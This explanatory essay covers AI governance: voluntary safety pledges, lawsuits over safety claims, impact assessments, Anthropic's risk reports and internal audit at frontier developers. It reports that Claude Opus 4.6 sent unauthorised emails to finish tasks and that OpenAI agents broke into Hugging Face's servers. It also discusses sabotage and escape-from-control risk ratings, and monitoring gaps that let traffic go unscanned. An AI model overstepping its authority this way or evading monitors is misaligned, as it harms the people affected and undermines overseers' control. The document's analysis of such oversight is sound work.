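According to Futurism, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead". To test this reasoning with invented figures, suppose four developers are about to release equally powerful models without adequate safeguards, and each release carries an independent 2% chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 7.8%. If one developer pauses, it falls to 5.9%. If all four wait for safeguards that cut the risk to 0.5% each, it falls to 2.0%.

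If one developer pauses alone, only it loses customers, staff and investment. Everyone shares the benefit, including its three rivals, which also gain its customers. All four can foresee this, so they may all release even if each would prefer that everyone waited. A pledge that only some of them sign does not solve this problem.

But in this example a lone pause still makes the world safer. Anthropic's case also depends on a claim in its policy that the least careful developers would then set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. With these figures, a pause increases the total risk only if it raises the risk from each of the other three developers from 2% to more than about 2.7%. Neither Anthropic nor its critics have settled the empirical question of whether one company's absence would have that effect. A company that profits from carrying on has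 an obvious interest in believing that it would.

A conditional promise, in which each company pauses if the others do, avoids the disadvantage of pausing first. It works only if the companies can check on one another. Anthropic's new policy has such conditions, but Anthropic says it often lacks the information to apply them. The accord's outside auditors could supply some of this information, but only if rivals or a trusted body could see their findings. An agreement among six signatories would also not be enough if a developer outside the accord, for example in China, caught up.

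### When a voluntary statement binds

Breaking a pledge is not illegal in itself, but a pledge is also a public statement, and such statements can have consequences under several areas of law.

American federal and state laws forbid businesses to deceive consumers. A claim is usually deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the decision to buy or use a product, and regulators often don't have to prove intent. The Federal Trade Commission has applied the federal law to privacy promises for decades. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the commission accused it of violating an earlier settlement over such promises. Courts generally excuse "puffery", vague praise that no reasonable buyer would rely on. "Our model is trustworthy" may qualify, but a court can check the claim that "outside experts test every model before release". A promise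 about the future is harder to challenge, since a company that meant to keep its word and then openly changed its mind may not have deceived anyone.

Contract law helps fewer people. A customer probably cannot enforce a pledge signed at the White House as a contract, because the customer was not a party to it and gave nothing in return. A large customer can write the promise into its own contract with the developer. If the pharmacy chain whose app gave the wrong answer about a painkiller had made the developer promise to follow the developer's published safety framework, the chain could sue if the developer broke that promise, but the woman who took the painkiller generally could not.

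Companies that sell shares to the public must also describe their business accurately. In the United States, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration document, usually without proving that the company meant to mislead them. A developer that falsely told investors it followed its safety framework would risk such a claim. The same rule gives companies a reason to warn investors frankly about risks. Basu describes a leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus that warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

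California's law on frontier models requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic complies with the state laws through documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its more ambitious aims. The policy may therefore fall outside the duty to follow a published framework, although an attorney general might dispute that.

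### The suits of October and November 2026

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in a court of their own state. They share lawyers, and long passages of the complaints are identical. The main allegation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, while its products were harmful. The states cite cases in which they say ChatGPT encouraged suicide or violence, or gave dangerous medical advice. They also accuse the company of falsely describing its product as "trustworthy and reliable".

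The states draw some of their evidence from OpenAI's voluntary commitments. They describe a façade of safety that included the company's largely abandoned non-profit status and an unfulfilled pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research. They are probably referring to OpenAI's 2023 promise to use a fifth of the computing power it had then secured for research on controlling superhuman AI. There was no penalty for breaking that pledge, but the states are now using it to argue that the company misled the public.

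According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the states want financial penalties and a court order stopping OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Florida had brought a similar suit in June, and in September it asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI responded that it had already paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. If so, it made the kind of unilateral pause that Kaplan had said would help nobody, although a state was also asking a judge to impose something stricter.

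On 12 November four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and ask the court to bar further development of the most advanced models. They allege that the companies' conduct creates a public nuisance, citing past incidents and the danger of worse ones.

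The non-profits make more use of the companies' warnings than of their promises. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Amodei putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites a passage in Anthropic's share registration about the scale of harm that a catastrophe could cause. That passage protects Anthropic against investors who might say it hid the danger, but it is also evidence that Anthropic knew of the danger and carried on. The plaintiffs also face obstacles, since private parties who sue under this law have to show that they lost money or property.

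No court has found the companies liable for any of these allegations. Reuters mentioned no ruling in either group of cases in its 13 November report, and Florida's motion was still pending.

### Whether lawsuits teach companies to promise vaguely

A lawyer might advise a developer to talk about values and avoid numbers, because courts can test a specific promise but may dismiss a vague one as puffery. State laws that penalise a company for breaking its own framework give the developer another reason to avoid specific promises.

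The evidence so far only partly supports this worry. Pledges such as the 2023 commitments were vague before anyone sued over them. Anthropic replaced its pause commitment with softer goals almost eight months before the eight states filed their complaints, citing competition, uncertain tests and slow governments. Companies evidently have enough commercial reasons to avoid firm promises even without the threat of a lawsuit.

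The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. But some of these frameworks lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Legal pressure may make frameworks longer without making them easier to test, though nobody knows what the companies would have written otherwise.

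Vague claims may also protect companies less than they hope. The eight states are challenging the general claim that ChatGPT is trustworthy and reliable, as well as the more specific pledge on computing power. The non-profits' suit could have a worse effect if companies respond by keeping quiet about danger. Securities law limits such silence for companies that sell shares to the public, but a chief executive can still decline to give an interviewer a numerical estimate of the danger.

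Governments could reduce the problem when they ask for pledges. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that companies report their progress, for instance six months after signing. A company could still refuse to sign, but the public would know it had refused.

The courts' rulings on OpenAI's statements will matter more than the filing of the suits. If a judge dismisses the complaint about "trustworthy and reliable" as puffery but lets the one about a specific amount of computing power go to trial, developers will have good reason to stop putting figures in their pledges.

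## Impact assessments before release

In an impact assessment, a company forecasts before release whom a particular model could harm and how badly, and sets out how it will respond. Public pledges, by contrast, mostly describe how a company means to treat all its models.

Impact assessments come from environmental law. Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to write a detailed statement of the environmental effects of a major project, such as a dam or highway, and of the alternatives, before going ahead. A court can order an agency to redo an inadequate study, but under that law it cannot make the agency choose the less damaging option. Privacy regulators later adopted similar studies for systems that handle personal data.

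*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) adapted the method to software that public agencies use in making decisions. It proposed that each agency tell the public which systems it has or plans to buy, assess their effects, let outside researchers study them, take public comments and give people a way to challenge a poor assessment. Company versions generally keep the self-assessment but leave out the public comments and the right to challenge.

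### Assessing a pharmacy app

Suppose the pharmacy chain had assessed its medicines app before launching it. A full assessment has eight steps:

1. Describe the system and its uses. The team records which model the app runs on, who will use it, and which uses the chain rules out, such as working out doses for babies.
2. List the affected groups. These include customers, but also people who never open the app, such as an elderly father whose daughter asks on his behalf.
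3. Identify harms. The team thinks through each use and each group, then checks its list against past incidents and published catalogues. Gipiškis and colleagues designed their catalogue of risk sources to serve as such a checklist, but warn that it is not exhaustive.
4. Rate how likely and how severe each harm is.
5. Choose mitigations. The app could pass every question that names two medicines to a pharmacist. The team then rates the harm again.
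6. Decide. Someone with the authority to stop the launch judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and signs.
7. Publish the assessment, or at least a summary.
8. Revisit it when the developer updates the model, when customers find new uses for the app, or after an incident.

### How one rating can reverse the order

Gipiškis and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Many organisations score risk by rating each from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two ratings. The pharmacy's ratings below are invented.

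| Harm | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app misses a dangerous drug interaction | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| The app shows a customer's medicines to someone who shares her account | 4 | 3 | 12 |

If the team could afford to fix only one problem before launch, it would fix the privacy leak. But if the team rated the likelihood of a missed interaction 3 instead of 2, that harm would score 15 and rank first.

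The evidence may not show which rating is right. Suppose a rating of 2 means between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, and a 3 means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. An app that misses an interaction once in 12,000 conversations gets a 2, and one that misses an interaction once in 8,000 gets a 3. In a test of 10,000 conversations, the team should expect about one miss in either case, so it would choose between 2 and 3 largely by judgement.

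Multiplying the ratings also distorts the comparison. Each step in likelihood on this scale means ten times as often, so a 4 is a hundred times as likely as a 2, but multiplying counts it as only twice as likely. If each step in severity also means ten times as bad, the two harms in the table pose equal risk, because the leak is a hundred times as likely and a hundredth as serious. Raising the missed interaction's likelihood by one step then makes it ten times as large a risk as the leak, although its score is only 15 compared with 12.

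A team can avoid some of this by estimating frequencies directly and giving a range. It can also decide in advance to rank a possible death above any number of minor harms.

### Templates and standards

Microsoft published the template for its responsible AI impact assessments in 2022. A product team lists the system's intended uses and, for each, the people affected, the benefits and harms, and how much humans oversee the system. The team then describes known limitations, what happens if the system fails or someone misuses it, and its first ideas for mitigation. The team describes harms in words rather than multiplying scores. A project gets extra review if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The pharmacy app would qualify because a wrong answer could injure a customer. Microsoft doesn't routinely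 publish completed assessments.

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, has a wider scope. It covers when in a system's life to carry out an assessment, what to record, and how to consider effects on individuals and society, including those of foreseeable misuse. It complements ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard that requires companies that follow it to assess impacts. ISO/IEC 42005 itself offers guidance and sets no requirements that a company could fail to meet.

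Human rights impact assessment starts from people's internationally recognised rights and then examines how the product could affect them. Under the United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, assessors judge a harm's severity by how grave it is, how many people it affects and whether it can be put right. A company that cannot address every harm at once starts with the most severe. In the pharmacy example, a fatal bleed would come before a privacy leak whether its likelihood was rated 2 or 3, so the order would no longer depend on that doubtful rating. Companies should also consult the people who may be harmed, and cannot offset a violation of one group's rights with a benefit to another group.

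An impact assessment helps most if it comes early. Facebook published one on its role in Myanmar in November 2018, more than a year after the army began a campaign of violence that drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya out of the country.

The OECD's 2026 *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* applies the organisation's standards for responsible business to companies that develop or use AI. *What Companies Need to Know About the OECD's New Guidance* (Bradley, 2026) describes six steps, from adopting a policy to putting right the harm a company has caused (remediation). Microsoft's template has no equivalent of the last step. The guidance also covers the whole chain of companies behind an AI product, so a developer would consider its suppliers as well as its customers.

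Like the other instruments, the guidance is voluntary. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, lobbied for a stronger text. It welcomed the guidance's focus on the most serious risks, but complained in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the final version does not identify many of the human and environmental risks of AI. Companies using the guidance therefore have to identify those risks themselves.

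### When the developer does not know the uses

Teams filling in Microsoft's impact assessment template start with the intended uses, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list them all. Developers handle this problem in two ways, and the largest developers do both.

One approach is for developers to assess broad classes of use, such as health advice, recruitment or programming, and pass the results to deployers, who then assess their own products. A developer might tell a pharmacy how often the model missed drug interactions in tests, and that the tests were only in English. Much of this information appears in system cards, which Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes as technical reports on a system's capabilities, safety testing, limitations and safeguards.

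A card can contain specific, unflattering information about a model. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, occasionally sent unauthorised emails to finish a task, according to its card. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reproduces the finding. Better instructions made the model less likely to take too much initiative when it wrote code, but not when it operated a computer through the screen. A deployer who reads the card could use this to decide which of the model's actions need human approval.

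The other approach is to look for dangerous capabilities, whatever the model's intended use. For instance, the developer assesses how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon and publishes its conclusions in a risk report. The developer does not have to predict its customers' products, but the assessment leaves out most of what those products do, including giving advice about painkillers.

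### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic ran a pilot in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined only the danger that models might act against their developer's wishes in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. The first full report, in February 2026, covered four dangers and all the company's models, including those that only its staff use.

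| Danger | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
| Models automate research so fast that they upset the balance of power or escape control | Very low |
| People with few resources use a model to make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups use a model to make new chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

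Anthropic said its risk reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the ratings are in words, without probabilities. For each danger, Anthropic considers how much risk its models add to that already posed by rivals' models, and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. A company's models could add little risk simply because its rivals are equally careless.

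Anthropic based its argument about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 on several points, none of which it considered enough on its own to rule out the danger. Similar earlier models had shown no warning signs in wide use, and tests of Opus 4.6 found no evidence that it was consistently pursuing a dangerous goal. Anthropic also thought the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such a goal, and too poor at planning without written reasoning to do much harm while monitored.

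Some of the evidence came from other Claude models. To check whether training might reward a model for seeking power, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the training tasks from 0 to 100 for this risk. No task it graded scored above 18, but the grading failed to run on a few tasks. Using a model makes it practical to inspect more tasks than people could read, but the grader could share the blind spots of the model it helps to assess.

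The evidence on automated research was thinner. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one internal set of research tasks. A score below 0.6 would have led Anthropic to rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. The company then relied heavily on a survey of 16 technical staff. None of them thought it more likely than not that the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. The outside evaluator METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had conceded that ruling out this capability required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

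For known weapons, Anthropic had run a trial in which participants spent two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those with Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, although all of the latter made critical errors. Anthropic reported this result for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 instead of repeating the trial. The rating therefore depends mostly on safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous exchanges and checks on customers who are exempt from them.

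Anthropic also concluded that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because staying at the frontier lets it do safety research and advise governments. Gipiškis and colleagues would not leave this judgement to a company's management alone. In its scaling policy, Anthropic says that outside bodies should ideally decide whether such arguments are good enough.

### What changed by August

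The second full report appeared on 14 August 2026 and covered the period up to 15 July. It is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, and treats the two kinds of weapons as one danger. Anthropic now expresses the risk of misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developer's intentions) as the product of three factors: the probability of harmful behaviour, the expected harm if it happens, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The pharmacy example multiplied two factors in the same way. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepts the formula as true by definition but questions whether anyone can measure the factors.

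According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's arguments still pointed to a very low risk, but the company rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 attributes this loss of certainty to incidents involving models' behaviour during cybersecurity tests, which Anthropic and others had disclosed. The report also introduced "Model 2", an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was less confident than before in its assessment of that model, because its most concrete tests no longer show improvement.

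According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were missing from contractors' exchanges for eleven months. Anthropic introduced the filters in May 2025, so the gap must have included February 2026, when its report cited them as a reason to rate the risk from known weapons very low. Contractors are easier to trace than anonymous customers, so the danger was probably smaller than the figure of 133 million chats suggests. The gap still weakens the February report, because its rating assumed that the filters ran everywhere.

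System cards can inherit such mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, relied on an earlier finding that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. Three weeks later, the August report raised the company's rating to "low". The summary of the earlier card, for Claude Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5, had also read "low" at first, until Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" to match the main text. Readers have little way to tell how much the risk differs between the two ratings.

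Findings about a model's abilities can change a release. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because it was much more capable than earlier models. The company's rating of the alignment risk hardly changed; its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk as very low, though higher than before.

### Who chooses which impacts count

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that assessors construct impacts rather than simply finding them, because they choose which harms to count and a measurable proxy for each. If they leave a harm out, nobody measures it and the company does not have to answer for it.

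Anthropic gives priority to dangers that are likely and could do great damage, that AI clearly makes worse, and that look plausible given history. It leaves child safety, self-harm and most cyberattacks to other research and policies. In May 2026 it also revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to focus on whether a model can replace scarce human experts. Mowshowitz worries about looking only at that route. Misbehaviour in cybersecurity tests led Anthropic to raise its rating, yet the August report has no separate category for cyberattacks. Mowshowitz finds that omission odd, and he fears that readers will treat the listed dangers as the only ones that matter.

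Anthropic defends its focus on a few dangers by arguing that studying them closely produces better safeguards than surveying many superficially. This is reasonable for catastrophic risks, as long as someone assesses other risks with similar care.

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst argues that companies tend to turn assessments into a compliance exercise because they want to make money and avoid liability. A frank list of harms could become evidence that the company knew about them. Non-profits suing Anthropic and its rivals are now trying to show such knowledge using the companies' own warnings. Selbst still sees value in requiring assessments, because regulators and the public can learn from the records how companies make these decisions. The disclosure about contractors supports this point, since outsiders learned of the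 gap from a document Anthropic chose to write.

Involving the people affected can change which harms an assessment lists. Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists about weapons, which makes sense because few others understand them. For everyday harms, customers often have the useful knowledge. People on blood thinners might have told the pharmacy that they usually call them "heart pills". If the team had tested the app only with the drugs' proper names, it would have underestimated how often the app misses an interaction. Correcting the rating from 2 to 3 would have changed which problem the team fixed first.

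Consultation achieves little if the company can ignore it. An American agency has to respond to substantive comments on a draft environmental statement, and opponents can sue if the final study is inadequate, whereas a company that runs a focus group doesn't have to respond to the participants. It is also hard to know whom to consult about a general-purpose model, since almost anyone could be affected. The developer can consult people about uses it expects to be common, such as health advice, but if a pharmacy builds an app on the model, it is up to the pharmacy to consult the app's customers.

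## Internal audits and reporting to the board

An impact assessment can be wrong because the safeguards it relies on do not work as its writers believe, as with the filters missing from Anthropic's contractor chats. In an internal audit, employees who did not build or run the safeguards check whether those safeguards work. The term can mean either an examination of one product before launch or a permanent department that reports to the board of directors, and a company can have one without the other.

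### Auditing one product

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a method for auditing a product before launch. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. They accept that such an audit will be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", unlike most AI development. One of their invented examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when its software detects a smile. The audit has five stages:

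1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the product is for and which of the company's principles apply. They write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment. The product team supplies its requirements document and a statement of the principles it works to. For the photo booth, the worst outcome seems to be an annoyed customer.
2. **Mapping.** The auditors find out who built which part, and interview them. They produce a map of the people involved, a diagram of the system and a report on the interviews. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a product could fail and what would follow. The booth could fail people with autism, or people whose culture frowns on smiling in formal photographs.
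3. **Collecting artifacts.** With a checklist, the auditors confirm that the product team has written the documents it should have. These include a model card, which gives the model's intended uses and its performance for different groups, and a datasheet on the training data. The booth's datasheet shows that about 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under.
4. **Testing.** The auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks from the mapping stage. They record the results and draw up a chart that rates each risk by likelihood and severity. The booth turns out to work less well for groups with few faces in the data.
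5. **Reflection.** The auditors compare the results with the company's principles and, together with the engineers, write a plan to reduce the risks. They file all the documents in a design history file and summarise them in an audit report. The booth's makers might retrain the model on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off unless a customer turns it on.

In the other example, a tool that screens families for child abuse, the audit might end with the company cancelling the project. Both cases are hypothetical, so they explain the method but don't show that it prevents harm. The method is also harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because scoping starts from an intended use. Auditors would have to pick a few uses, such as summarising job applications, and could easily pick the wrong ones.

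The method does not cover how a company decides which products to audit. If managers make that decision, they can keep auditors away from a product without interfering in any audit.

### The three lines

Banks and other large companies often divide the work of managing risk into three "lines". In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) applies this model to AI companies:

- **First line:** the people who build and run the product, and manage its risks. At an AI developer, these are mainly research leads and product managers.
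- **Second line:** risk, legal and compliance staff, who advise the people running the product and challenge their decisions.
- **Third line:** internal auditors, who check everyone else's work and report to the board, usually through its audit committee.

If the chief risk officer tells the board that the risk of misuse is low, the head of internal audit tells it whether the method behind that rating is sound. Without internal audit, non-executive directors, who work part-time, depend on what the executives choose to tell them.

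The model became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisations used it, rising to 96% at financial institutions. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. There is some evidence that internal audit on its own does. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, though their perceptions may have been wrong.

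Critics of this risk management model say that the people running a product are rewarded for profit rather than caution, that risk staff grow too close to them, and that each group may assume another has dealt with a problem. Schuett thinks a company can fix these faults by how it sets the model up.

### Why frontier developers might need auditors

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) gives three reasons for developers of the most advanced models to add the third line, internal audit.

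Auditors could find safety practices that seem sound in writing but do not work. The people who test a model during training often also built it and want to release it. They may not test for a dangerous capability, or may play down a worrying result. Auditors could question how the company chose its tests, sit in when staff discuss the results, and check whether the company follows its own safety framework.

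Internal auditors could give the board independent information. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information from them. Schuett uses the case to show how much can depend on what directors know, though he does not claim that auditors would have changed the outcome.

Internal auditors could also take reports from staff who fear their own managers. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous could tell the auditors without taking secrets outside the company.

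Schuett accepts that audits cause delay, that executives may gain influence over the auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. He sees outside auditors as a supplement to internal audit, since they know less about the company and usually examine it only at intervals. His argument is persuasive, but it rests on plausible reasoning and evidence from other industries. A weak audit department could also make directors overconfident.

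### One finding, from discovery to repair

Suppose a developer has a monitoring system that scans conversations for attempts to make weapons or break into computers, and an internal auditor wants to know whether it scans all the traffic. If she takes her sample from the system's own records, every conversation in it will have been scanned, because the records leave out any the system missed.

She therefore starts with the billing records, which another team keeps. Customers paid for 200 million requests last week, but the monitoring system logged only 188 million. The missing 6% came through a service for large overnight jobs, which the company launched in March and never connected to the monitoring. Comparing the totals is a better test than checking a few requests. If she drew 10 at random from the billing records, she would have a 54% chance of missing the gap. With 50, the chance would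 be 5%.

She also needed access to both sets of records. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that auditors who cannot see operational or technical information can judge only how a control is designed. The developer's written policy of monitoring all traffic would have passed such an audit.

The auditor writes up the finding. A sample write-up by Gomez and colleagues includes a risk rating, the problem, its effect, a recommendation, management's response and a named owner. The auditor rates the gap as high risk, recommends connecting the overnight service within 30 days, and asks for a search of the unscanned traffic. The head of engineering becomes the owner.

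There are several ways to bury the finding from here:

- **The rating.** The head of engineering argues for "medium", because most customers of the overnight service are well-known companies. He may be right. But if the board committee sees only high-rated findings, the change also keeps this one from the directors. The report should record the auditor's first rating and who asked her to change it.
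- **The summary.** An executive tells the board that monitoring covers 94% of traffic. This is true but leaves out that anyone who wants to avoid monitoring can use the overnight service. The auditor should be able to address the committee without executives editing her report.
- **The deadline.** Managers postpone the repair every quarter, or formally accept the risk because scanning would slow the service. The committee should see a list of overdue repairs and approve any decision to live with a serious risk.
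- **The closure.** The engineers say they have fixed the problem and close the ticket. The auditor should close it herself, after comparing the totals again for several weeks and sending harmless test requests that ought to set off an alarm.

Even after the repair is verified, the developer does not know what customers did with the service between March and the audit. To find out, it has to search the old conversations, if it still has them. In the sample by Gomez and colleagues, a company had deleted data before it could investigate an incident, and the auditors recommended keeping flagged conversations for longer, for example 90 days. That would not help here, because the monitoring system missed these conversations and so never flagged them.

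Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, while Gomez and colleagues estimate that major models are released roughly every 110 days. If the last audit had been in February, the March launch could have gone unchecked for 11 months. Gomez and colleagues suggest adding automated checks and rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks. A daily comparison of billing and monitoring totals would cost little and could have revealed the gap within a day.

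### What the largest developers disclose

Developers publish more about their committees than about their auditors' findings. In 2022, Schuett concluded from public information that big technology companies, including Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, had internal audit departments, but that these often neglected AI's risks to society. In the 2024 revision of a later article, he found no public sign that frontier developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had set up internal audit departments.

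The five companies differ in what they have disclosed about oversight and reporting channels:

- **Anthropic.** The board has to approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The October 2024 version promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about the officer in charge. Anthropic also has a team whose job is to show how its methods for controlling models could fail. The team does some of the work of an auditor, but an auditor would also need a direct line to the board.
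- **OpenAI.** The board's Safety and Security Committee gained the power to delay a release in September 2024. A separate Safety Advisory Group brings together staff from across the company. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024.
- **Google DeepMind.** It has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which in 2023 dealt mostly with the company's AI principles.
- **Microsoft.** In 2024 the board's environmental, social and public policy committee oversaw the company's work on responsible AI.
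- **Meta.** It set up an Oversight Board with outside members, but that body rules on posts on Meta's platforms, not on whether to release a model.

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are publicly traded, so American law requires their audit committees to give staff a confidential way to complain about accounting. This requirement doesn't cover AI safety, so an engineer worried about a test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons would need a different channel.

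Under the EU code of practice, all of these companies except Meta must assign someone to assess how they manage severe risks and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The nearest equivalent for Meta is the White House accord, which calls for an internal checking team and a board committee. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks, rather than just particular models and security controls. Outsiders can learn that a committee exists, but they usually can't tell whether it would be told about a gap in the monitoring.

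### The dismissals at OpenAI

Internal auditors work for the company they audit. Raji and colleagues concede that this gives auditors a shared interest with the people whose work they examine. Auditors also need engineers to show them where the problems are, and the company can dismiss either.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Their work involved checking the company's safety, though none was an internal auditor. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator brought in after OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Balesni also worked on the investigation into the break-in, and Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough.

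*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not publicly identify the information.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its short-term interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they kept to the working norms of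 the time. They warn that their former colleagues will not know what is allowed if behaviour that was normal a month earlier can now get people fired.

The public evidence is not enough to show who is right. What Korbak says he was told is consistent with either a real breach of confidentiality or a punishment for being too frank with an evaluator. OpenAI has good reason to protect some information, since details of how its agents broke into Hugging Face could help other attackers. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking openly, because employees who do not know which rule the three broke may decide to tell evaluators as little as possible. So far, the main evidence that this is happening is the researchers' own impression.

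Google had similar disputes with two of the people who devised the audit method. Timnit Gebru said Google fired her in December 2020 after an argument over a research paper, while Google said she had resigned. Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents out of the company.

### Protecting the people who check

A developer could reduce this problem by writing down what staff may share with an evaluator and who can approve exceptions. Employees who followed these rules, or who asked first and kept to the answer, would then be safe. If the company did dismiss someone, it could point to the rule that person had broken.

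Before a developer dismisses an employee, someone other than the employee's managers should review the evidence. Under the internal audit profession's standards, the board approves the removal of the head of internal audit. A developer could extend this protection to the rest of the audit team and to safety staff who work with outside evaluators. A board committee would check whether the rule cited for the dismissal was clear, whether the company had applied it to others, and whether the employee had recently raised a concern. If OpenAI's committee had done this and published a short account of its findings, outsiders would have had more evidence than two conflicting statements.

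Auditors also need protection from subtler pressure. The board should set their budget and the pay of the head of audit, who should not receive a bonus for a launch. Gomez and colleagues warn against letting people audit controls they recently helped design, and suggest a waiting period for staff who move from safety teams into auditing.

California's SB 53 gives some of these protections legal force. Large frontier developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and share reports with directors at least quarterly. The law forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

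The list does not include outside evaluators. The law also protects people who have reasonable cause to believe that something is seriously wrong, whereas Korbak says he was doing his ordinary job. A developer could close this gap by promising, in its contract with an evaluator, not to punish staff who answer the evaluator's questions in good faith. The developer could still dismiss someone who gave secrets to a competitor.

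## Testing performance, fairness and security

Internal and external auditors test a model on a few thousand cases and then make a claim about millions of others. As Verma, Padh and Thelisson point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), AI auditors mostly lack the standard measures that financial auditors have for such work, so readers of an audit have to judge how well each result supports the claim based on it.

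### How much a score proves

Suppose a developer tests its model on 1,000 questions about medicines, and the model answers 900 correctly. If the developer drew the questions at random from those that customers ask, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy on customers' questions runs from about 88% to 92%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true accuracy in about 95 tests out of 100.

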